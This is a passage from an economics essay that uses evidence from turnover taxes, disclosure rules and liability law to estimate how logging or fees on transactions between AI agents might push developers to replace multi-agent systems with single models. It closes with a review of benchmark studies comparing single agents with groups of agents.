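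The gap between old and new firms hardly narrowed over the following year. Hansen and colleagues conclude that the market might never fully recover from a tax that lasted only twelve months. One year of data is weak evidence for "never", and one of their calculations suggests that the older firms kept adjusting. That calculation accounts for each week's share tending to resemble the previous week's, and it shows the share falling by 3 points at first and 7.4 points eventually.

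The long-run figure has also changed between versions of the research. VoxEU's *Taxing marijuana*, a column on a 2017 version, reports that the integrated share fell from 94% to roughly 90%, and that the drop was about four times as large among firms in their first week of business. A 2019 conference version, *The Welfare Costs of Gross Receipts Taxes*, puts the short-run elasticity at 0.1 in magnitude and the long-run elasticity at more than three times that. In the journal version, which has the same title as the 2021 working paper, Hansen, Miller and Weber (2022) keep the short-run figure of −0.15 but describe the long-run elasticity as "about twice as large", which would make it about −0.3. The working paper's −0.39 is therefore best read as the upper end of a range. In every version, the long-run response is at least twice as large as the short-run response.

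AI developers would probably adjust slowly too. A study of only the first few months of a new logging duty would mostly capture developers whose products already depended on other companies' agents. Developers who designed their products after the duty began would be freer to respond. If they built single systems to avoid it, they might keep those systems after a government repealed the duty. But AI products have shorter lives than drying rooms, so the effect of a repealed duty might fade faster than in Washington.

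### Growers with too few drying rooms

Production also rose. Indoor growers planted 23% more after the reform, counting only plants they later harvested. Hansen and colleagues treat this as a 23% rise in output, and the figure is the same in the journal version. The estimate excludes outdoor growers, who account for about half of the market, because their planting is seasonal.

This is because an integrated firm can sell only as much as its smallest stage can handle. Suppose a firm can grow 100 kilograms of plants a month but dry only 70. Under the tax, it would have lost a quarter of the price on any plants it sold to another manufacturer, so it might grow only 70. Without the tax, it can grow 100 and sell the extra 30 to a manufacturer with spare drying space.

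The records fit this account. Growers that sold plants to other firms in the year after the reform increased their planting by about 30% more than other growers, whose planting barely changed. The comparison is imperfect because it sorts growers by what they did after the reform. A grower that expanded for an unrelated reason would have had plants to spare, and so would probably have been counted as a seller.

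It does help with a different objection, that better prices might have encouraged planting even if nobody had begun to trade. The reform changed two taxes at once, and *Shifting tax incidence* (Hansen, Houghton and colleagues, 2025) found that it shifted benefits toward manufacturers, although standard theory predicted that retailers and consumers would gain too. But better prices should have encouraged every grower, including those that used all their own plants.

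The tax had been hardest on small manufacturers with little or no growing space of their own. The share of their sales that came from plants grown by other firms rose by more than 15 percentage points, and their total sales rose by about 80%. Among larger manufacturers, the change in that share was too small to distinguish from zero.

An AI system can usually run more copies of itself when demand rises, so it is less likely to be short of capacity in this way and is more often limited by its weakest skill. Suppose a fee leads the coordinator of a financial report to extract the figures with its own model when a specialist would have done it better. Every later step then uses the worse figures, and the harm from the fee includes errors in the report as well as the money it collects. Developers with one very good agent and no others would lose most, like the manufacturers without growing space.

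### Chinese manufacturers and the services they bought

China's reform removed a smaller tax from a much larger part of the economy. Before 2012, Chinese service firms paid a business tax of 3% or 5% on their revenue, while manufacturers paid VAT. A manufacturer that hired a software company paid a price that included the business tax, and it couldn't deduct that tax. If its own staff wrote the software, there was no business tax. Manufacturers complained that the system forced them to become "big and comprehensive".

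The government began replacing the business tax with VAT in Shanghai in January 2012. Other regions followed later that year, and by August 2013 the change applied nationwide to transport and to "modern services" that included research, IT and consulting. Manufacturers could now claim credit for the VAT they paid on these services. The government set the new rates above the old ones so that service firms would pay about as much tax as before.

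In *How Distortive are Turnover Taxes?*, Xing, Bilicka and colleagues (2022) studied firms listed on the Shanghai and Shenzhen stock exchanges from 2009 to 2017. To estimate how the service firms would have fared without the reform, they used a comparison group of manufacturers that do little business with the affected service industries and so had little to gain from the change. They then compared the growth of the two groups, a method called difference-in-differences.

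The comparison group consisted of manufacturers in industries with below-median links to the affected services. The links were measured with American input-output tables, which show how much each industry buys from every other. Chinese tables would have been a poor guide because the old tax might already have led some Chinese manufacturers to stop buying services. Before the reform, the comparison group's sales had grown at a similar rate to those of the service firms.

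Relative to this group, the service firms' sales rose by 22%, their spending on research and development by 18% and their employment by 17%. They also became less dependent on their biggest customers, as the share of sales that went to the top five fell by about 7%. The service sector as a whole had been growing faster than manufacturing since 2011, but Xing and colleagues attribute much of that growth to new firms. Their sample excludes new firms, so the sector's growth is less likely to explain the result.

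They attribute the gains mainly to manufacturers outsourcing more. The service firms' tax burden did not change significantly, and neither did the prices of the goods that some of them exported, so lower taxes or prices probably don't explain the gains. The most direct evidence is from a government tax survey of around 700,000 firms a year, in which manufacturers with strong links to the service industries increased their spending on outside services by about 6% relative to those with weak links.

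The 6% rise in outsourcing and the 22% rise in sales come from different data, which may be why the first looks too small to account for the second. In the tax survey, the service firms' sales rose by only 7.5%. Xing and colleagues suggest that smaller firms responded less, and that the survey mixes independent service firms with manufacturers' own subsidiaries, which may have lost work to outsiders. The 7.5% figure is probably the better guide for a typical firm.

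The survey has no figures for how much service work manufacturers did in-house, so it can't show whether their spending on outside services grew because they stopped doing the work themselves or because they wanted more of it in total. *Value-added tax expansion reform and specialization in China* (Wang, Huang and Anwar, 2025) provides some evidence of a change inside companies. It uses listed companies' descriptions of their own business to show that some began to sell services they had previously provided only for internal use. An AI developer that built its own agent to avoid a fee could likewise offer that agent to other companies once the fee was removed.

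The larger half of the listed service firms gained most, whereas in Washington the small manufacturers gained most. A turnover tax seems to have suppressed specialisation in both places, but the two cases don't consistently show which size of firm suffers.

### Choosing partners in India

A company can respond to a tax on transactions by changing whom it deals with, without doing more of the work itself. In *Taxation and Supplier Networks*, Gadenne, Nandi and Rathelot (2023) studied this in West Bengal, India, using tax records of 4.8 million yearly supplier-client relationships. Firms with yearly sales below 5 million rupees (about $71,000) could either pay VAT and claim credit for the VAT on their inputs, or pay 0.25% of their sales and claim no credit.

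A client in the simplified scheme therefore has more reason to look for a supplier that charges no VAT. Gadenne and colleagues found that trade was partly separated between the two groups. VAT-paying firms sold 14 percentage points more of their output to other VAT-paying firms, and bought 7 points more of their inputs from them, than simplified-scheme firms of similar size, location and product did.

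Firms may also join the VAT scheme because their partners are already in it. To separate the two effects, Gadenne and colleagues followed the same pairs of firms over time and found that a firm bought more from VAT-paying suppliers when it paid VAT itself. They also found that a firm would be 12 percentage points more likely to pay VAT if all of its partners did than if none did.

Rules for AI agents could divide trade in the same way. If registered agents could deal easily with each other but had to complete extra checks before dealing with unregistered ones, two separate markets might form. A marketplace would then record fewer transactions even if no developer had moved any work into a single system. The decline alone would not show that integration had happened.

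In July 2017, India replaced a patchwork of central and state taxes, some of which businesses couldn't deduct, with a national goods and services tax (GST). Under the GST, a buyer gets credit for the tax on its inputs only if the supplier has registered and reported the sale, which made records more valuable to buyers. *Self-Enforcing Tax Design and Supply Chain Formalization* (Patnaik, 2026) uses the accounts of 12,024 companies to compare those that had paid a lot of non-deductible tax with those that had paid little. For companies with average exposure to non-deductible taxes, documented purchases of raw materials rose by about 6%, while indirect tax payments fell by 8%.

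The effect on purchases grew from 6% in the first year to 11% five years later. Patnaik attributes this growth to demand for invoices spreading up the supply chain, as suppliers that register to keep their customers then want invoices from their own suppliers. The exact path is uncertain because the estimates for the years before the reform are noisy and the effect dipped in the fourth year.

These figures count documented purchases, so a company could raise them without making less in-house. It might have switched from an unregistered supplier to a registered one, or begun to document purchases it had always made. Patnaik favours such explanations because the change was concentrated among private Indian companies, while state-owned and foreign companies, which already faced stricter audits, showed no significant response.

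The reform is more useful as evidence about R, the benefit two parties get from having a transaction recorded. Buyers earned a tax credit for every purchase their suppliers reported, and recorded trade grew. The taxes in Washington and China gave the two parties nothing in return. Those cases are good evidence that a plain fee on transactions between AI systems would move some work into single systems, but weaker evidence about a logging requirement that also gave both companies something, such as protection from liability.

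### A tax cut that increased integration

Another Chinese result seems to contradict the others. In *Tax reform and corporate vertical integration*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) used 21,356 yearly observations of Chinese firms and found that cutting the VAT rate increased vertical integration. If replacing a turnover tax with VAT led manufacturers to buy more from outside, it is odd that a lower VAT rate led firms to do more themselves.

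But a VAT with full credits doesn't favour making things over buying them, whatever its rate. Parts priced at $100 before tax cost a firm $100 after the credit, whether the VAT is 10% or 5%, though at the lower rate the firm pays $5 less up front.

Yang and colleagues attribute the increase mainly to easier financing, both from firms' own funds and from outside. Buying a supplier or building a new department takes money up front, and a tax cut leaves firms with more of it. In terms of the earlier condition, B (the burden on outside deals) stays at zero, while E falls because capital is easier to get. The effect was stronger among firms with high debts or heavy tax burdens, as we would expect if financing were the cause. It was also stronger among state-owned firms, which fits this explanation less well because they can usually borrow more easily.

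The result agrees with Moriconi's finding that manufacturing became less integrated where taxes on production rose most. It also suggests that the effect of regulating transactions between AI systems would be hard to measure. If large AI companies began to do more of their suppliers' work after such regulation, they might be responding to it, but they might also have found it easier to raise money that year.

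### How large the effect could be for AI

None of these elasticities applies directly to AI, but the model that Xing and colleagues use helps to show what the size of the effect depends on. A firm in the model combines services it buys with similar ones that it produces itself. A turnover tax at rate *t* on the bought services multiplies the ratio of bought to in-house work by

(1 − *t*)^*s*

Here *s* is the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which the ratio changes when the relative cost of bought and in-house work changes by one percent. It is high when the two are close substitutes. Gadenne and colleagues estimate it at between 2.9 and 4.9 for Indian firms choosing among suppliers. With Washington's figures for integrated and other cannabis, the formula gives about 2 in the short run and about 4 in the long run. These estimates are roughly similar, although the Indian ones concern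 a choice between suppliers and the Washington ones a choice between buying and making.

| Elasticity of substitution | Fall in the ratio of bought to in-house work with a 1% tax | With a 5% tax | With a 25% tax |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 (Washington, short run) | 2% | 10% | 44% |
| 4 (Washington, long run) | 4% | 19% | 68% |
| 20 (hypothetical, near-identical work) | 18% | 64% | over 99% |

A fee on AI transactions would probably be much smaller than 25% of the price, except on very cheap calls. For that reason alone, the effect should be smaller than in Washington. But a developer with a capable general model may be able to bring a task in-house by changing a few lines of code, whereas a cannabis firm had to build a drying room before it could do its supplier's job, and a Chinese manufacturer had to hire programmers.

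If the developer's own model does the task about as well as the supplier's agent at a similar cost, *s* could be far higher than in any of these studies. With an elasticity of 20, a 1% fee would have about the same effect as a 5% tax has with an elasticity of 4. If the supplier's agent is much better at the task, *s* will be lower and the fee will change little.

An agent marketplace could measure this directly by randomly assigning different fees to similar agents and counting how many jobs their customers stopped sending. But a trial of a few months would miss developers who hadn't yet designed their products, and in Washington the newcomers responded most.

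## How disclosure and liability rules moved activity across firm boundaries

A turnover tax takes a known share of every sale. A logging duty burdens companies partly by revealing information they would rather keep private, and liability costs them little unless something goes wrong. Disclosure and liability rules have both shifted work across firm boundaries in the past, and liability seems to have shifted it in both directions.

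### Share trading inside brokers

An investment fund that wants to sell a million shares has a reason to avoid a public exchange. The exchange displays the order, other traders see a large sale coming, and the price may fall before the fund has sold much. A broker can prevent this by buying the shares itself or by finding another client to buy them.

The EU's Markets in Financial Instruments Directive (MiFID), which took effect in November 2007, gave brokers more freedom to fill clients' orders in-house, because governments could no longer make them send share orders to the national exchange. Exchanges and similar venues also had to publish the prices and quantities on offer before each trade, a duty known as pre-trade transparency. Lawmakers foresaw that brokers might avoid this duty by dealing in-house, so they created the category of "systematic internaliser" for firms that regularly fill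 clients' orders from their own account outside any exchange. These firms also had to publish quotes, but only for frequently traded shares and only up to a standard trade size.

Only about a dozen firms registered. Many large brokers ran "crossing networks" instead, which matched one client's order with another's. A broker that only matched clients wasn't trading from its own account, so it fell outside the new category, and it didn't count as an exchange either.

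MiFID II closed this gap in January 2018. A broker that wanted to match clients' share orders with each other now needed a licence as a trading venue. The law also capped how much trading venues could do without showing prices first, and required investment firms to trade most shares either on a venue or with a systematic internaliser. French Business Law's *Article L533-32 of the French Monetary and Financial Code* defines a systematic internaliser as a firm that trades with clients outside a venue often enough and on a large enough scale, though smaller firms can volunteer. Volunteering made sense for many brokers, because clients could then keep trading with them off the exchange and leave them to publish the details of each trade.

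Lawmakers had hoped to move trading onto exchanges that display orders. The Federation of European Securities Exchanges (FESE, 2019) reported that only a little of the dark trading went there, and that most of it went to systematic internalisers and to venues for very large trades. By 2019, systematic internalisers had 18% of turnover in the 600 European shares of the STOXX index, and over-the-counter trades, made privately between two parties, had another 22% (FESE, 2020).

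FESE represents the exchanges that lost this business, and over-the-counter figures include technical transfers that nobody would have sent to an exchange. But France's market regulator, the AMF, found a similar share for internalisers. In the first quarter of 2020, 36 of them handled between 15% and 20% of the money traded in French shares, depending on the month. The TRADE, a trade magazine, reported, citing the same research, that pre-trade transparency applied to only 22% of what they traded during the main part of the day. So the law brought brokers' internal trading into a regulated category, but brokers still did most of that trading without first publishing a price.

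Regulators have since been tightening the rules for internalisers. In July 2020, the EU markets regulator ESMA proposed requiring them to quote for larger amounts, according to a summary by Hungary's central bank (MNB, 2020). According to Finance Magnates' *ESMA Reviews EU Equity Trading Shifts as Liquidity Remains Stable*, the rules now include stronger transparency duties for internalisers, and in 2026 ESMA asked for evidence on how trading had shifted between 2022 and 2025. AMAFI, which represents French investment firms, accepts that the share of continuous trading on exchanges with visible orders has fallen, but wants more analysis before conclusions are drawn about the harm.

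These figures show that trading moved inside brokers, but not how much of the move was caused by disclosure. Internalisers paid no exchange fees, and at first they could offer prices in smaller steps than exchanges were allowed to use, so some business would probably have moved anyway. The trades also stayed more visible than work inside an AI model would be, because an internaliser still deals with an outside client and has to publish most trades afterwards, which is how FESE and the AMF could count them.

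### Trades between companies in the same group

Lawmakers tried to extend a duty to deals inside the firm through MiFID, but they deliberately left many such deals out of derivatives law. After the 2008 financial crisis, governments required banks and other large users to put many standard derivatives through a clearing house, a company that stands between buyer and seller and pays if one of them fails. Each side has to post collateral, which ties up money.

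Suppose a bank's Paris subsidiary sells an interest-rate swap to a client, then uses a second swap to pass the risk to a sister company in Frankfurt that manages such risks for the whole group. Only the first swap brings new risk into the group. If both swaps had to go through a clearing house, the group would post collateral twice, and it might stop managing its risks in one place.

The EU's derivatives regulation of 2012 therefore exempts the internal swap from clearing if both companies are fully included in the same consolidated accounts and share central procedures for measuring and controlling risk. The group has to notify its regulators 30 days in advance, and they can object. American regulators adopted a similar exemption in 2013 for companies under majority common ownership. To prevent evasion, they added that if a group company passes on a risk that came from an outsider, the swap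 with the outsider generally has to be cleared or qualify for its own exemption.

Internal swaps that are exempt from clearing can still be subject to record-keeping rules, and at first both sets of rules required some reporting of them. But in 2019 the EU dropped the reporting requirement for many internal trades in groups whose parent is not a financial company.

These exemptions are evidence of what lawmakers consider reasonable, but they are little evidence of how companies respond, since few would merge just to avoid posting collateral on swaps. An AI rule written the same way would exempt all six handovers in the financial report once one company owned the four agents. A condition like the American one would keep the dealings with the customer covered, and a requirement for central risk control would at least oblige the owner to monitor the handovers itself. Neither condition would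 restore the record of handovers lost when a single model replaced the agents.

### Firms too poor to pay

Liability works differently because its cost depends on how much a company has to lose. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analyses an injurer with $30,000 in assets who might cause $100,000 of harm. The injurer can't pay more than $30,000, so he treats the accident the same as one that would cause $30,000 of harm. Lawyers call such a person or firm "judgment-proof".

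Suppose a $500 precaution would cut the chance of this accident from 2% to 1%. It prevents an average of $1,000 of harm, so it is worth buying. Under strict liability, the injurer pays for any harm he causes, but he can pay at most $30,000. The precaution therefore saves him only 1% of $30,000, or $300, so he doesn't buy it. Under a negligence rule, he pays only if he failed to take proper care. The same $500 then frees him from liability altogether, saving him 2% of $30,000, or $600, so he buys it. Shavell concludes that poor injurers behave better under negligence rules, although very poor ones won't take care under either.

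Such a firm may not buy insurance either. At a 2% risk, a fair premium for full cover would be $2,000, and $1,400 of that would pay for harm the firm would not otherwise have to pay for. In Shavell's model, a risk-neutral firm buys no cover.

A rich company can limit its liability by having a poor one do its dangerous work. In 1973, Allied Chemical handed production of the pesticide Kepone to Life Sciences Products, a small company run by two former Allied employees. Alberini and Austin (1999) recount in *Accidents Waiting to Happen* that Kepone dust covered the plant's floor and that the emissions sometimes stopped traffic nearby. The government fined Life Sciences $3.8 million but never collected, because the company was by then worth $32.

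### Hazardous work and small firms

Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, tried to find out how common this was. They studied dangers such as workplace carcinogens, which can take decades to cause disease. A small company can make its profits and close long before anyone sues. According to Hansmann and Kraakman's *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts*, American states usually let victims pursue the shareholders of a dissolved company for only three to five years.

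Changes to the law in the early 1970s made such claims more threatening. Using a regression, Ringleb and Wiggins found that the entry of small firms between 1967 and 1980 rose faster in more hazardous industries. They attributed this to larger firms getting rid of hazardous stages of production. Brooks (2002), in *Liability and Organizational Choice*, cites their estimate that efforts to avoid liability raised the number of small American corporations by about 20%.

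That is a large effect, but the data don't identify the motive. Hansmann and Kraakman accept the general finding but point out that Ringleb and Wiggins didn't separate independent small firms from subsidiaries of large ones. A new subsidiary can leave the same people doing the same work at the same site, so some of the increase may be only a change in legal form.

*Taxation, Fines, and Producer Liability Rules* (Hamilton 1998) shows that small firms could multiply even if every firm could pay in full and none was trying to escape a debt. Suppose the harm from an accident grows with the square of a plant's output, so that a plant making 10 units would cause $100 of harm, while two plants making 5 units each would cause $25 apiece. Once firms have to pay for harm, smaller plants become cheaper to run, and new firms enter. In one of Hamilton's examples, the best output for a firm is √(*b*/*β*),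 where *b* is the part of the harm that doesn't depend on output and *β* measures how steeply the rest rises. If *β* quadruples, each firm's output halves.

Alberini and Austin compared chemical spills across American states from 1987 to 1995, when the number of states with strict liability for cleaning up contaminated sites rose from 27 to 40. After adjusting for the fact that states with serious spills were more likely to adopt strict liability, they found that it made spills less severe. They also found signs that riskier work had gone to small firms. In the abstract of another version of *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, they are more cautious, writing that small firms may have specialised in riskier processes but had not necessarily grown in number.

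Companies may also be unable to shed liability this easily. Schwarcz argues that a company that sells assets to an independent buyer normally receives cash for them, which victims can claim. The company becomes harder to sue successfully only when it pays that cash out to its shareholders. He considers widespread use of such schemes unlikely, and an earlier critic, James J. White, had found no evidence that they were increasing. This argument concerns a company's existing assets, so it is less reassuring about a new company that never had any.

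### Who carried the oil

In March 1989, the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled 11 million gallons of crude oil off Alaska. Congress responded with the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which raised federal liability limits and let states set their own. Twenty of the 23 coastal states put no limit on a company's liability. Shipping companies and President Bush warned that the large oil companies would leave the trade to small operators with old ships and few assets.

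Brooks found the opposite in records of crude oil shipped by water between American ports. The roughly twenty largest oil companies carried 28.8% of it in 1989, 62.2% in 1990 and 66.7% in 1996. Their American tanker shipments rose by 114%, while their domestic crude shipments in Britain, where the law hadn't changed, rose by 12% in 1990 and fell back the next year.

Brooks explains this with a second effect of using a poor supplier. Such a supplier takes less care and so has more accidents, and under vicarious liability the firm that hired it may have to pay whatever the supplier can't. In his example, a job is worth $100 if nothing goes wrong. Good precautions cost $10 and leave a 1% chance of an accident, while weak ones cost $2 and leave a 2% chance. The supplier has $500. The table shows the two firms' expected joint profit if the hiring firm does the job with good precautions and if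 the supplier does it with weak ones.

| Chance that the hiring firm must pay the rest | Accident costs $1,000: do it inside | Accident costs $1,000: hire the supplier | Accident costs $2,000: do it inside | Accident costs $2,000: hire the supplier |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | $79 | $86 | $69 | $86 |
| 60% | $79 | $80 | $69 | $68 |
| 100% | $79 | $76 | $69 | $56 |

If the hiring firm can never be held liable for the supplier, doubling the damage makes outsourcing more attractive. If the chance of being held liable is 60%, doubling the damage leads the firm to do the work itself. In this example, the hiring firm can't solve the problem by paying the supplier to be careful, because it can't see how much care the supplier takes or fine the supplier more than the supplier owns.

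If a contractor's ship spilled oil, Florida could charge the oil company that owned the cargo for cleanup costs that the ship's owner didn't pay. Customers might also blame the company whose oil washed ashore. Chevron told Brooks that the best way to limit its risk was to manage the shipping itself.

The speed of the change is a weakness in his figures. The Act became law in August 1990, yet the large companies' share of cargo more than doubled for that year as a whole. Their share of American tanker capacity stayed at about 31% until 1991 and reached 42% only in 1996. They may have begun to operate ships that others owned, but a change in how the records named operators could look much the same. The slow rise in ownership is therefore better evidence of integration than the sudden jump in cargo, although it happened because independent owners cut their fleets faster than the oil companies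 did.

Many oil companies, however, put their American shipping into separate subsidiaries, often with names that didn't mention the parent. Exxon Shipping became SeaRiver, though Exxon denied that it was trying to avoid liability. Brooks counted subsidiaries as part of their parent, so his figures show the large companies running more of the shipping even as some of them legally separated it from the rest of their business.

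van 't Veld, Rausser and Simon (1997), in *The Judgment Proof Opportunity*, cite a count of the ocean-going tankers that traded with the United States. Companies with a single ship owned 29.6% of them in 1980 and 45.5% in 1991. Much of that rise may have come before the Act, and the count includes ships that brought oil from abroad, which Brooks's domestic figures leave out. They also describe a Texas trader who offered to own refiners' oil while it was at sea, and so bear the liability, for at least 10 cents a barrel.

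A subsidiary can also change how much care a company takes, even when no work moves. In 1998, the Supreme Court's *Bestfoods* decision made it harder to hold a parent company liable for a subsidiary's pollution. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (2019) compares subsidiaries' plants in places where the decision changed the law with those in places where courts had already applied the narrower rule. Over the next five years, emissions to the ground rose about 5–9% more at the plants where the law changed.

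### Liability in a chain of agents

In the share-trading and tax cases, firms could reduce their burdens by dealing with fewer outsiders. But an accident creates the same claim whoever does the work, so bringing the work inside moves the liability to a richer company instead of removing it. Liability would therefore counteract a logging duty's incentive to bring work inside if AI companies could leave the damages with a supplier too poor to pay them, and strengthen that incentive if they couldn't.

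Suppose the financial report overstates revenue because Agent C misread a filing, and an investor who relied on the report loses $2 million. Agent C's owner has $50,000. If only the owner of the agent that made the mistake is liable, the company behind Agent A benefits from buying from a cheap, careless supplier, and might even set one up.

The hazardous industries are a good guide to AI companies in some respects, but a small AI company can start without a factory or ship. Its founders can rent computers, license a model and close down within months, possibly before anyone notices a faulty analysis. In Shavell's model, any part of a penalty that exceeds the value of the company's property would have no effect on an A-corp, the AI-run company that Arbel and colleagues propose. A developer could also use one model in twenty subsidiaries. Regulators who logged deals between the subsidiaries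 would see more handovers than before, but each subsidiary would have less money to compensate victims.

The oil trade is the better comparison when customers know whom to blame. A bank that buys the report deals with the company behind Agent A and probably hasn't heard of Agent C. It will expect that company to pay, and may leave if the company doesn't. A2A also hides how a supplier's agent does its work, so the company can't easily tell a careful supplier from a careless one, which is the problem Brooks describes. Larger damages would then give the company a reason to extract the figures itself.

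The oil case seems the closer comparison for products that large AI companies sell under their own names, since these companies have money and reputations to lose. Ringleb and Wiggins's account fits better where little-known operators offer agents to strangers in an open marketplace. How far the law holds one company responsible for another's agent will partly determine which situation becomes more common.

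Transaction logs could also affect whether companies use outside suppliers. A record that Agent C returned the wrong figure helps the company behind Agent A shift the blame, which makes outside suppliers safer to use, but a record that Agent A ignored an obvious mismatch makes them riskier. Supervising a supplier closely can also create liability. In 1972, a court in Washington State found enough evidence to treat Standard Oil as responsible for an independent contractor's negligence, largely because it had given the contractor safety manuals. If courts treated AI companies the same way, a company might avoid checking its suppliers' agents to avoid liability for their mistakes.

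The escrow deposits that Tomašev and colleagues propose would make even a supplier with few assets lose something, but a $10,000 deposit is a small part of a $2 million loss. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, considers stronger rules that require a firm to own a certain amount or carry insurance before it may operate. Compulsory insurance tends to make firms more careful if the insurer can see what precautions they take. Both requirements can also shut out firms with few assets, including some whose work is worth the risk. Small specialist agents would be among the first excluded, and some of their work would pass to larger companies that can do it inside their own systems.

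## What it costs to replace several AI systems with one

Large companies can take over a specialist's work only if their own systems do it well enough. How well they do it determines E, the extra cost of having one system do the whole job, in the earlier condition. Researchers have measured something close to E by giving the same tasks to a single agent and to a group of agents.

Most of these experiments use groups made up of copies of one model. They show what happens when the handovers are removed, but they are weaker evidence of what happens when a group loses a specialist that has a better model or its own data.

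### One agent or several on the same budget

A group of AI agents can look better than a single agent just because it uses more computing power. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tried to hold computing power constant across 260 combinations of task, model and form of organisation. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, though newer models have since overtaken all nine. Each model worked alone and in four kinds of group. In a centralised group, for example, a coordinator assigns work to three other agents and checks their results.

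| Task | Success rate of a single agent | Success rate of a centralised group |
|---|---:|---:|
| Entry-level financial analysis | 35% | 63% |
| Office work (email, calendars, customer records) | 63% | 62% |
| Finding information across websites | 32% | 32% |
| Fixing bugs in real software | 52% | 51% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 28% |
| Making objects in the game Minecraft | 57% | 28% |

The financial tasks resemble the four-agent report. A single agent ran its searches one after another and covered too little of the subject. In a group, one agent handled news and regulation, another the company's filings, and a third its operations. Each could start without the others' results and send the coordinator a short summary.

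In tasks like the Minecraft ones, by contrast, each step depends on the one before, so a handover between agents has to pass on the whole situation. The messages also use up a budget that a single agent would use for the task. To make a diorite wall, an agent looks up the recipe, places six blocks of diorite and crafts the wall. The centralised group gave one agent the recipe, a second the inventory and a third the crafting, although the recipe takes one quick lookup and every agent can see the inventory. In Minecraft, all four kinds of group did worse than the single agent, by 39% to 70%.

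The computing budgets were probably less equal than Kim and colleagues intended. They report the same average number of reasoning tokens (words or pieces of words) for every setup. But their settings allowed a single agent 10 rounds of reasoning and action, while a centralised group could take up to 45, with three agents each taking three rounds in each of up to five cycles. Some of the gain on financial analysis may come from the extra rounds.

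Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, controlled the budget more strictly by giving a single agent and five kinds of multi-agent system the same limit on thinking tokens. The test questions required combining several facts. At every limit except the smallest, which left no room for useful reasoning, the single agent came first or was statistically tied for first.

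Their explanation comes from information theory. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything a single agent has in front of it, and M the messages that one agent in a group sends to the next. Since the sender writes M using only C, the messages can't reveal more about the answer than C does:

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

Here I measures how much you can learn about one thing from another. The inequality guarantees that the best possible reader of C does at least as well as the best possible reader of M. But real models miss things in long or messy texts, so a good summary from another agent can still help them.

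A group also needs to beat the simplest way to use extra computing power on one model, which is to run it several times and take the most common answer. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, audited nine studies and found 123 comparisons in which a group had beaten one run of a single model. In 53 of them, the advantage disappeared when the single model could answer several times. In one of the studies, a debate among five agents was right 71.5% of the time, compared with 67.0% for a single run, but a simple vote among the five agents' first answers, before any debate, was right 74.7% of the time.

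A single agent does not always match a group on the same budget. *SwarmBench* (2026) gave a single Claude Haiku 4.5 agent as much money per task as a group of agents had spent, and let it keep revising its work. On one kind of task, the extra money raised its score from 26 to 31, while the group scored about 40. Haiku is a small model, and the strength of the model matters a great deal.

### Strong models lose from working in groups

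The best evidence on current models concerns data analysis. *Same Context, Different Agents* (Sourati, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 1,514 tasks that required combining files, databases, documents and web pages. Each model worked alone with all the tools, and also in a group with a planner, several specialists and a verifier that accepted their results or sent them back. Every member of a group ran on the same model.

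The three strongest models, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, scored between 61% and 70% when working alone and about 5 points lower on average when working in groups. Their scores fell only on tasks that combined a database with documents and web search, not on tasks that involved only files or a single database.

The older GPT-5.5 scored 21% alone and 58% in a group. Alone, it answered more than half of the questions without opening the data, whereas in a group the planner required the specialists to supply evidence. To check whether the gain came from extra calls, Sourati and colleagues made a single GPT-5.5 agent use as many calls as the group. This closed at most 37% of the gap. The agent typically looked at the data once, then repeated an answer until it ran out of calls.

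GPT-5.4 had a similar problem, but a change in its settings fixed it and replaced a whole group. By default, the model doesn't reason before it answers. When Sourati and colleagues switched reasoning on, its score on one set of tasks rose from 37% to 72%, above the 63% it reached in its best setup without reasoning. The cost rose from 7 cents a task to about 20 cents.

Kim and colleagues estimated that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds at about 45% of a set of tasks. This estimate is weak evidence on its own because it depends on a coefficient that they can't distinguish from zero, but Sourati and colleagues found a similar threshold. Groups of agents did worse than a single agent in 13 of the 17 cases where the single agent scored above 45%, and better in 17 of the 18 cases where it scored 45% or less.

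If this pattern holds, each improvement in models will make a single agent the better choice for more tasks, with or without a rule on transactions. For a while, groups of agents can still do better on harder tasks. On web browsing, for instance, Kim and colleagues found that Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 36% alone and 50% in its best group, although it was stronger than any of the models in their main experiment.

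### Training a group's work into one model

The simplest way to replace a group of AI systems is to have one model play every role in turn within a single conversation, which requires no training. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) tested this and found that the single model matched or slightly outperformed the original groups at a much lower cost. Much of the saving came from the model's cache, which stores the results of processing earlier text so that the shared material doesn't have to be processed again for each role, as it does with separate agents. The method works when all the roles use the same model, so it can't reproduce a specialist that runs on a different one.

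*Chain-of-Agents* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) trains the roles into the model itself. The developer first records a group of agents at work. For the financial report, a recording would contain Agent A's orders, the filings Agent B found, Agent C's figures and Agent D's analysis. The developer keeps the successful runs and turns each into one continuous transcript, with labels that mark where the role changes.

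The developer then trains a model on these transcripts. Given the beginning of a transcript, the model predicts what comes next, and training adjusts it to make the recorded continuation more likely. After enough examples, it can take a new request, plan the work, switch between the roles and call the tools without any other agent.

The last step is reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks whose answers a computer can check, and training makes the choices in its successful attempts more likely. The model can then depart from the group's way of working if another approach succeeds more often.

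The resulting models set records at the time on web and coding benchmarks. The project's page, OPPO Research Institute's *Chain-of-Agents* (2025), has versions with 3 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), which is small compared with leading models. But these records show only that the models beat their rivals. To estimate E, a developer would need to compare the trained model with the group whose work it learned from, on the same tasks, and add the cost of training.

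In *AgentArk*, Luo, Jin and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to debates, in which several agents criticise one another's answers. Their trained model takes as much computing to run as one agent, and they report that it reasons and corrects itself about as well as a group. The developer does the extra computing once, during training, instead of repeating it for every question.

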